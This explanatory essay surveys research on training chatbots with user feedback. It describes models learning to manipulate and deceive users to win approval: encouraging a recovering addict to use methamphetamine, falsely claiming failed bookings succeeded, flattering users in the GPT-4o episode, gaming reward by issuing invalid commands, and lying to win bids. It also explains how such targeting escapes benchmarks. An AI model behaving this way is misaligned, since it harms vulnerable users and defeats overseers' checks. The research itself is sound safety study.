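A model in training usually knows nothing about the paid evaluators who judge its work, but a chatbot's users may have told it about their jobs, marriages and worries. If it learns from their ratings, it can learn which replies please which people. Two experiments tested what a model learns when some of its users approve of replies that are bad for them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, let the model see signs of who these users were. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, hid what each user wanted from the model.

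Companies have good commercial reasons to train on user feedback. Users provide it for free, it tends to produce a chatbot that people enjoy using, and it lets developers fit replies to individual tastes.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly. They trained it in rounds, each with four steps:

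1. The model talks to simulated users about problems that another language model wrote.
2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down.
4. Training makes replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely.

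They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. They call feedback "gameable" if a model can make it positive by harmful or dishonest means, and at first all the simulated users gave gameable feedback.

| Setting | What the user wants | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit or plan, such as gambling or theft | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
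| Bookings | A flight, hotel, restaurant or event booking, which always fails | To claim success, talk the user out of booking, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something risky, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | An opinion on a political question | To agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

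As with the software installer, the booking assistant's user can't see the failed attempt. The advice setting is the least realistic. Simulated users who took the risky step always enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation higher, so the model gained by persuading them to take it.

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the training method can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce, and safety training had made harmful ones rare. Small differences between mostly harmless replies were apparently enough for the method to push the model towards behaviour that raised its ratings. Harmful behaviour also rose sharply in three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

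### Singling out 2% of users

Many people who talk to a therapist would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. For the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues therefore created a second group of users, who rated sound advice highly. Each user had a short profile, like the notes a chatbot with memory might keep. The profiles of gameable users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles implied that the user made their own decisions.

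Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the gameable share fell. In one comparison, a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days said he could hardly stay awake at work. The model told him to take a small dose when his profile described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggested exercise or meditation when the profile described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

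Because the word "gullible" might itself reveal which users to target, Williams and colleagues tried other cues, this time with half of the users gameable. In one version the groups differed only in their favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that calling someone gullible may make a model more careful with them at first.

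Williams and colleagues also gave both groups identical opening messages, so that the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with the others. A model that can't reliably tell the groups apart can therefore harm people who would never have rewarded it for doing so. They expected these rates to depend on how common gameable users are, since an uncertain model has to act on how likely a user is to be gameable.

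When Williams and colleagues asked a trained model to write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme test, the profile stated that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user, and only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. The researchers call these justifications "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who find arguments for what they already want to do. They don't treat the justifications as proof that the model intends to manipulate, because its written reasoning may not reflect how it arrives at a reply.

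### Safety data and filters

Developers could try to prevent this by continuing safety training alongside the training on user feedback. Williams and colleagues mixed in two public collections of examples that show which of two replies is safer or more helpful. Harmful behaviour in the therapy setting fell only slightly, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

They also tried a filter. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation before training and removed those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tested four versions:

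- a general question about whether the behaviour was harmful
- a longer prompt with a list of principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with a low threshold for removal
- the general question again, but with the rejected conversations kept as examples of what not to do

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and it failed in two different ways.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model learned instead to steer users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. The judge let much of this steering through, even though Williams and colleagues had told it that users couldn't see the booking attempts and that hiding an error counted as deception. A traveller with a false confirmation will find out at the airport, whereas a user who has dropped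 the trip may never learn that there was an error.

In the therapy and politics settings, the judge did detect harmful replies and removed most of them, leaving borderline conversations that it classified as harmless. Training on these still produced a model that often gave clearly harmful replies, probably because the borderline conversations encouraged the same behaviour as the ones the judge had removed.

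Filtering training data can also create a new incentive. Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, trains its Composer model on the reactions of real users. It originally discarded any example in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, to avoid the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as bad instead of discarding them. Williams and colleagues tried the corresponding fix in their experiment by training against rejected conversations, but it worked less well. Training against subtle steering requires a judge to notice it first, whereas a program can reliably recognise an invalid command.

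### When the user's goal is hidden

Zhang and colleagues studied a milder behaviour, telling people that they did nothing wrong. They used a training environment from *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at the Chinese company Tencent designed to make chatbots more empathetic. The model talks to simulated users, each with a personality, a problem and a private goal for the conversation. After every reply, the simulator updates the user's emotion score, which ranges from 0 to 100, and the final score divided by 100 is the model's reward. In 24.6% of the 500 user profiles, the user's private goal is to hear that they were not at fault. The model sees what users write but not their goals.

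In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied only the share of these validation-seekers, which they set at 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. They tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as endorsing the poster only if it said they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

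The original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, endorsed 34% of the at-fault posters. Models trained without any validation-seekers endorsed 34–36%, so training for empathy did not by itself make the model more lenient. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the rate by 3.1 points according to one AI judge and 4.4 according to another.

Endorsement of at-fault posters rose even when the post asked the model to say directly if the poster was in the wrong, a request that Zhang and colleagues added to some posts. Across the models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement rose by 11 points with this request and 13 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The request also had little effect on the original model, lowering its endorsement rate by less than 4 points.

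### A lower bar or worse judgement

A model that endorses more at-fault posters may have become worse at recognising fault. It may also recognise fault as well as before but require stronger evidence before it mentions any. Signal-detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates these possibilities. Let H be the share of not-at-fault posters the model endorses and F the share of at-fault posters it endorses. Then

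discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A high d′ means the model treats the two groups very differently, and a low c means it endorses people readily, regardless of group.

The table applies these formulas to the original model, the average change Zhang and colleagues measured for a 50-point rise in validation-seekers, and an invented model that has lost discrimination.

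| | At-fault posters endorsed | Not-at-fault posters endorsed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34% | 61% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| After the measured change | 50% | 79% | 0.81 | −0.39 |
| Invented model that has lost discrimination | 50% | 61% | 0.28 | −0.14 |

Both altered models endorse half of the at-fault posters, but the trained one also endorses many more of the people who did nothing wrong. Its criterion fell by 0.46 and its discrimination rose slightly. Zhang and colleagues call this a threshold shift, meaning that the model endorses people more readily whether or not they were at fault. The second AI judge gave a similar result, with a larger fall in the criterion and little change in discrimination.

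The model could still recognise fault, so teaching it to do so would not help much. Zhang and colleagues instead recommend changing the mix of users, for instance by adding some who reward the model for challenging them. They also tried penalising endorsement directly, but the results varied so much between training runs that they don't offer it as a solution.

### Why it matters what the model can see

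A made-up example shows how the same kind of user can lead to targeting in one case and a threshold shift in the other. Suppose each poster's fault runs from 0 to 10, and the model can judge it. A validation-seeker always gives endorsement 6 more points of reward than criticism. Any other user gives it 2 − f more points, where f is their fault, so they like endorsement when they are nearly blameless and resent it when they know they behaved badly. If the model can't tell the users apart and a share s of them are validation-seekers, endorsement pays on average when

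6s + (1 − s)(2 − f) > 0

which means

f < 2 + 6s / (1 − s)

| Share of validation-seekers | If goals are hidden, the model endorses | If goals are visible, the model endorses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Everyone with fault below 2 | Everyone with fault below 2 |
| 2% | Everyone with fault below 2.1 | All seekers, and others below 2 |
| 25% | Everyone with fault below 4 | All seekers, and others below 2 |
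| 50% | Everyone with fault below 8 | All seekers, and others below 2 |

When users' goals are hidden from the model, a small minority has little effect, because the model would lose more reward from the majority than it gained from the minority. As the minority grows, the model lowers its standard for all users, but it still distinguishes small faults from large ones. When the model can see users' goals, the minority's size doesn't affect how the model treats its members. This fits both experiments. Williams and colleagues found strong targeting of just 2% of users, and Zhang and colleagues found an effect that grew with the minority's share.

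The two studies also differ in their models, training methods and topics, so comparing them can't show that visibility is responsible. Zhang and colleagues tested whether it was within their own set-up by stating each user's goal during training, with 24.6% of users seeking validation. The resulting model endorsed at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation, whether or not they were at fault. It endorsed at-fault posters with other goals less often than the original model did, by 5 to 31 points depending on the training run. Endorsement of posters who asked for honesty still rose, but by only 3 to 4 points.

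Stating the goal changed who received undeserved endorsements but did not make the model's verdicts more accurate. Almost all the verdicts given to people who asked for validation were undeserved endorsements. Hiding users' traits from a model would therefore protect a vulnerable minority from the most extreme treatment, but it would expose everyone to a smaller change.

It is less clear what counts as visible. Zhang and colleagues also marked each user's type with an arbitrary tag, but the model did not learn to target users by it in the only run they tried. Williams and colleagues' model quickly learned from users' favourite colours, which were just as arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues caution that their run had settled into an unusual pattern of rewards, so they leave open whether the cue has to be meaningful.

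They ruled out several other explanations for the threshold shift. Models trained with more validation-seekers also moved further from the original model overall, but the effect remained among models that had moved equally far. It also remained, though somewhat smaller, when they replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by a model that wasn't given the user's goal. That model still had access to the user's reactions, which probably revealed some of the hidden preference.

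### Why the benchmarks missed it

A developer who ran standard tests would have noticed little change in the models in either experiment. Williams and colleagues used two tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one of toxic language. The sycophancy tests measure whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or an argument more when the user says they like it. Even the models trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as the original model. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original.

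Targeting is hard to detect with benchmarks because the test questions don't contain the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues compare it to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that only a particular signal triggers. Here nobody planted the behaviour, and the signal was a description of a vulnerable person. Continued safety training made detection even harder because it improved benchmark scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place.

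The threshold shift affects everyone, so a test can reveal it without a special cue, but some tests miss it because they measure something else. One test of validation counted most warm replies as validating, even those that told the poster what they had done wrong, and it found no increase in validation after training. On a set of sycophancy tests, the trained Qwen models scored within about 4 points of the original, although they endorsed 6 to 25 points more of the at-fault posters. Scores on a test of emotional intelligence varied between training runs but did not vary with the share of validation-seekers.

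Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at-fault and not-at-fault users separately and including people who ask for honesty. This would reveal a lower standard, but it could still miss a model that singled out a small group by some other trait. Williams and colleagues suggest looking for such a model by examining its replies to the kinds of conversation used in training. Outside testers usually don't have these conversations, and in the booking and advice settings even an AI judge that had them often missed the subtler behaviour.

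### Simulated users and real ones

Both experiments can be criticised for using no feedback from real people. A language model playing a gullible patient may reward bad advice far more consistently than a real patient would, and the researchers decided in advance what each kind of user would like.

Williams and colleagues reply that the incentive exists even if only a few users in a hundred, or fewer, reward harmful replies, provided the model can recognise them. They add that a trial on real users would be expensive and, for topics such as addiction, possibly unethical. Their argument is convincing about the incentive but weaker about what behaviour training would produce, since real ratings are sparse and noisy. They also cite the study by Wen and colleagues as evidence that models learn to mislead real people, but the later reanalysis of that study's code has made this evidence much weaker.

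Zhang and colleagues make a narrower claim, saying that nobody has yet tested whether real users would produce the same shift and that its size depends on how strongly the simulator rewards validation. One of their two AI judges was the same model that simulated the users, but the other came from a different model family. When two human annotators agreed on whether a reply was an endorsement, both AI judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

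Zhang and colleagues also examined empathetic chatbots that other groups had already released. Five of the six usable models were more likely than the models they were built from to endorse posters who were at fault and had asked for honesty. The researchers had predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one clearly did. The released models differ from their originals in many ways, so this comparison can't show what caused the difference.

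Wang and colleagues, who designed the environment, hoped to make reward hacking less likely. They reasoned that varied users would be harder to exploit than uniform ones, and that an emotion score with stated reasons would be more transparent than a learned reward model. In an independent audit, *Can You Break RLVER?*, S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026) ran 480 conversations to test the resulting models with simulated users who escalated, distorted the facts or demanded unconditional validation. The best trained model scored 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untrained model of the same size, but it was not measurably better at tracking the user's emotional state.

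The audit did not examine whether the models endorsed people who were at fault, but it found that the trained model detected users' hidden intentions 47% more often. A goal that is hidden at the start may therefore become visible to the model as a conversation goes on, and the model could then begin to target that user. Zhang and colleagues tested only single replies, so their experiment would not have shown this.

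Evidence from real users is closer to ordinary practice but less informative about manipulation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot partly on the heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. Users do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the hearts, combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and compared three versions of the chatbot in a live trial with at least a million prompts for each version.

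| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | — | — | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, so in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version with the highest weight on hearts learned to end conversations early, sometimes saying goodbye repeatedly to a user who hadn't finished. The chatbot also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be especially open to influence.

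Saying goodbye too often is a harmless form of reward hacking, but it shows that ordinary training on real reactions can produce behaviour that raises approval without making the chatbot more helpful. The reward model for hearts also had a potentially more damaging bias against justified refusals, which it sometimes scored low because users rarely reward a chatbot for saying no. The developers relied on the separate safety reward to correct this.

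About one in 300 of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis or thoughts of suicide, which gives a rough idea of how many users might be at risk. That is a smaller share than the 2% in the targeting experiment, and vulnerable people don't necessarily reward harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, which sometimes scored the reply with more potential to distort a user's beliefs or decisions higher.

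Meta's reward model took up to ten turns of conversation as input when predicting whether a user would leave a heart, so it could have learned that different people reward different replies. The live trial compared how often users left hearts, and that comparison can't show whether the chatbot had begun to treat its more vulnerable users differently.

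## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The update's training had included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users, the kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues had simulated. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI described what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the withdrawal, and in the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

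### What OpenAI released

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model's training separately, then combines them into one update. In the final stage of training, several reward signals score the model's replies on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The signals' relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

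OpenAI then checked the combined model in several ways.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, such as tests of mathematics, coding and chat | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

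The update did well in tests, but a few testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI released it because the trial users had responded well, and later called the release the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

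OpenAI wrote that the updated model had flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it supplied them.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

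OpenAI was less sure about why the model had become sycophantic than about what it had changed, what its tests had shown and when it had acted. In its first account, it gave one main cause, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, it offered an "early assessment" that each change might have contributed, though each had looked beneficial by itself. It believed that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

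To isolate the effect of the thumbs signal, OpenAI would have had to train the same update without it and compare the two models. Neither account includes such a comparison. GPT-4o was also sycophantic before the update. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and the commentary *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* notes that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before April.

A reward based on approval therefore probably helped push a deployed model towards flattery. Approval also influenced the decision to release the model, since the trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and users' preferences. A model that had learned to please people would tend to do well in the trial for the same reason it had done well in training.

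Neither account suggests that GPT-4o planned to win approval or intended to mislead anyone. A model can flatter people without having their approval as a goal, although Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy with a quotation about models that "single-mindedly" pursue human approval.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference training makes a model agree with users more often. Suppose a user's prompt x implies something false, and the model's answer y either agrees or corrects the user. Training favours answers with a high reward r, but penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour. The ideal result of this trade-off is

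π_new(y | x) ∝ π_old(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y))

where π_old and π_new are the probabilities of an answer before and after training, and β measures how hard training pushes for reward. When β is small, agreement becomes more common if

Δ = E[r | answer agrees] − E[r | answer corrects] > 0

The averages cover the answers the original model would give. If Δ is negative, corrections earn more reward on average, and the same training makes agreement rarer.

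The calculation is simplest when all agreeing answers receive one reward and all corrections receive another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βΔ). The table shows the result for a hypothetical model that agrees 30% of the time before training.

| Reward gap Δ | Agreement after weaker training (β = 1) | Agreement after stronger training (β = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 41% | 76% |
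| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| −0.5 | 21% | 5% |

The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that agreed 1% of the time would still agree less than 2% of the time after the weaker training with a gap of +0.5.

When rewards vary within each group, strong training can make a group more common even if its average reward is lower. Suppose every correction earns 0.5, while nine in ten agreeing answers earn 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, earns 3. Agreeing answers earn 0.3 on average, so very weak training slightly reduces agreement. But at β = 1, agreement rises from 30% to 43% because training heavily favours the few charming answers.

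The gap comes from people's judgements. In the standard model of preferences, a gap of +0.5 means raters choose the agreeing answer over the correction about 62% of the time. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since that person may hold the false belief. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users rating answers to their own prompts.

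OpenAI suspected that changes that looked safe separately had caused flattery together, and the same arithmetic shows how this could happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the primary reward favours correction by 0.5 and users' thumbs ratings favour agreement by 1. If thumbs ratings make up a quarter of the total reward, the gap is 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.125, so training still discourages agreement. Suppose a second change reduces the primary reward's preference for correction to 0.3. The gap is −0.3 with this change alone, but with both changes it is 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.3 = +0.025, so training encourages agreement.

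Shapira and colleagues tested their account with publicly available reward models. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average reward, and rarer on the others.

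These results support the mechanism, but they don't show that it caused the GPT-4o episode. OpenAI's accounts don't include the rewards needed to calculate the gap, and the theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation. Shapira and colleagues also derive a reward penalty for agreeing with false claims, just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. In the simple example with a gap of +0.5, the penalty is 0.5. They haven't tested it in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect when an answer endorses a false claim, including by implication.

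### Release checks and current models

After the episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials went well. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try updates early. In training, it intended to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, although users may later approve because the system has influenced them, as with Bob and the conspiracy feed.

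Developers have since reported progress in reducing sycophancy. OpenAI listed this among the advances in GPT-5. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 for sycophancy before release. It later found Claude Sonnet 5 "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" replies.

Independent measurements of sycophancy vary greatly with the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) used simple probes, such as whether a model accepts a false premise or retracts an answer when the user objects, and found almost no sycophancy in four recent models. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement over five messages. The models gave way or flattered the user in 26% to 64% of 390 conversations. Grok 4.6 did best and Gemini 3.8 Flash worst, while OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra failed in 27%. About a third of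 the failures were severe, and 94% of those the judge cited came after the model's first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed most of them.

These rates don't show how often ordinary users meet flattery, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the conversations to provoke it. They also wrote two candidates for each scenario and, when only one made DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fail, kept that one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was also one of the eight models tested. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6-Astra's failure rate to 3% and Gemini's to 7%. The models could evidently resist sycophancy when told to, much as the models in Zhang and colleagues' study could still recognise fault. But the instruction also made them colder. Gemini's failure rate rose from 5.5% to 42% in separate conversations that tested whether a model acknowledged the user's feelings. A prompt that asked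 for both accuracy and warmth avoided this, but left Gemini sycophantic in 25% of conversations.

Sycophancy shows little sign of a steady decline. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 102 models from 17 companies the same 60 messages, each from a user leaning towards one side of a decision. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in 3.0.

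### What flattery does to users

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how flattery affects people's judgement of their own quarrels. In one of their three experiments, 800 people discussed a real past conflict with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the chatbot again.

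People preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship, which makes approval a risky reward. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar result from an experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. They liked a validating chatbot more than one that challenged them, but felt they had learned more from the challenging one. A chatbot with no special instructions had much the same effect as the validating one.

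Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition, so their experiments can't show whether people would have judged better without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann included a group with no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, on matters such as investing or sharing money, after saying which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot favoured the side each person was leaning towards, but it still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected it to move the choices further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the result to people learning something from the advice and allowing for its bias.

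When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, this convergence almost disappeared. Participants also found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The two sets of findings are compatible if people prefer some validation to criticism but dislike excessive flattery. Approval would then reward a critical model for becoming more agreeable, but the reward would shrink as the model approached the level of flattery users like best, and reverse beyond it.

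## Agents competing for buyers, votes and attention

Unlike a chatbot seeking approval from a single user, a seller, candidate or influencer has to beat rivals for the same audience, and an honest pitch may lose to an exaggerated one. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win such contests and measured how often the trained models misstated facts.

### Training on an audience's choices

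El and Zou gave the models three tasks based on real documents. The models turned Amazon product descriptions into sales pitches, congressional candidates' biographies into campaign statements, and news articles into social media posts. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source. For each document, the model wrote two versions, with some reasoning before each.

GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, each with a short biography. One was Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Every character read both versions, wrote down its thoughts and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. El and Zou then used one of two training methods:

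- Rejection fine-tuning discards the less popular version and trains the model to produce the more popular one, along with the reasoning that led to it.
- Text feedback does the same, but also trains the model to predict what each character thought of the two versions. The model can then learn which parts of a pitch worked.

Neither method rewards false statements directly. False statements become more common only if they appear in versions that win, or alongside something else that wins.

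El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,024 documents per task and tested them on another 1,024. Each trained model competed against its original version, so a score of 50% would mean no improvement. In the sales task, customers always bought one of the two products, so total sales couldn't rise. The "6.3% increase in sales" in the paper's summary means that the trained model won 56.3% of the sales contests.

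GPT-4o checked each message against its source for misstatements. For sales, it judged whether the pitch would probably count as an unfair or deceptive practice under a test based on US consumer law. For the other two tasks, "disinformation" meant any number or quantitative claim that the source didn't contain. This definition catches a post that raises a death toll from "at least 78" to 80, but it would miss an invented quotation. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 18 of 20 messages for each of these three tests.

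### Large percentages of small numbers

In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Only the two social media figures come from the same trained model. The table lists each gain with the misstatements of the model that achieved it.

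| Task | Model and method | Gain in win rate (points) | Messages with misstatements | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | +6.3 | 2.28% → 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales | Llama, text feedback | +5.9 | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Llama, text feedback | +4.9 | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | +2.4 | 5.70% → 6.97% | +22.3% |
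| Social media | Qwen, text feedback | +7.5 | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama, text feedback | +2.4 | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o graded the pitches three times, and in two rounds it found the same rate, 2.54%, before and after training. The result for Qwen on social media is much more reliable. Posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49, and the three rounds of grading agreed closely. Llama, however, won more likes on social media while inventing fewer figures, whichever method El and Zou used.

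They repeated the experiment with characters defined by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again beat the original models, and deceptive marketing rose by 18% on average. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and social media disinformation fell in three of the four cases.

The misstatements can explain only a small part of the gains. Even for Qwen on social media, the share of posts containing an invented figure rose by only about 3.1 percentage points. If each of those extra posts turned an even contest into a certain win, they would add 1.6 points to Qwen's win rate, which rose by 7.5. The rest presumably came from style, emphasis and choice of facts, which can also mislead but which these tests didn't measure. In a separate study, 38 people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, almost the same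 rate as the simulated customers. What the model learned also works on people, but too few of its pitches contained misstatements to show whether people fall for them.

### A bidding contest

Agents can also adapt to competition by rewriting their own instructions, without any change to the underlying model. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models bid for a client's business in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its skills, costs and timetable, and the client saw only what the bidders said. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither bidder can honestly promise this, because one can do it for $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

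The bidders either made one proposal each or debated over several turns, in which they could challenge each other's claims. To test adaptation, Ying and colleagues let an agent play a five-round session, review what both sides had said and who had won, and rewrite its strategy once. The "evolution" in the paper's title refers to this single revision.

GPT-4o acted as the client and chose the winner. It also acted as an auditor, with access to the private profiles, and listed every false claim. From these lists, Ying and colleagues calculated the share of sessions with at least one false claim, the average number of false claims per session, and the share of turns with at least one.

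When the instructions didn't mention deception, the six models still made false claims in 84–94% of the single-proposal sessions. After the revision, all six won more often and lied in a larger share of their turns. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and its share of deceptive turns from 64% to 78%. The starting win rates are strangely low for contests where the client had to choose one of two bidders, so it is hard to know how large the improvement was.

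More deception did not always bring more wins. In debates with Qwen3-Max, Kimi K2 won 80% of the time when the instructions didn't mention deception and 66% when they allowed it, although its share of deceptive turns rose from 36% to 62%. Ying and colleagues conclude that restraint works better than indiscriminate lying. But both bidders were allowed to lie, and Qwen also lied more, so it may simply have benefited more. The researchers tested seven pairings under each instruction, and the bidder with more deceptive turns won most of the contests in eight of the 14 cases, about as many as expected by chance.

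Some agents revised their strategies under an instruction not to lie, which warned that "being caught will ruin your reputation". Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every contest, but about 40% of its turns still contained falsehoods. It made more than five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 after a revision without such guidance. The client never learned what the auditor had found, so being caught could not damage an agent's reputation with the client.

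### An audience that knows the speaker's incentives

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send, commit the speaker to nothing and can't be verified. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a biased speaker can communicate to a listener who knows about the bias. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains the standard example. The truth, t, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An adviser sees it and sends a message to a listener, who then chooses a number y. Their payoffs are:

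listener's payoff = −(y − t)²

adviser's payoff = −(y − t − b)²

The listener wants y to match the truth, but the adviser wants it to be higher by the bias, b. If b is 0.1 and the listener believes every report, the adviser will report 0.6 when the truth is 0.5. A listener who knows this will subtract 0.1, so the adviser will add 0.2, and so on. Exact reports therefore can't be credible.

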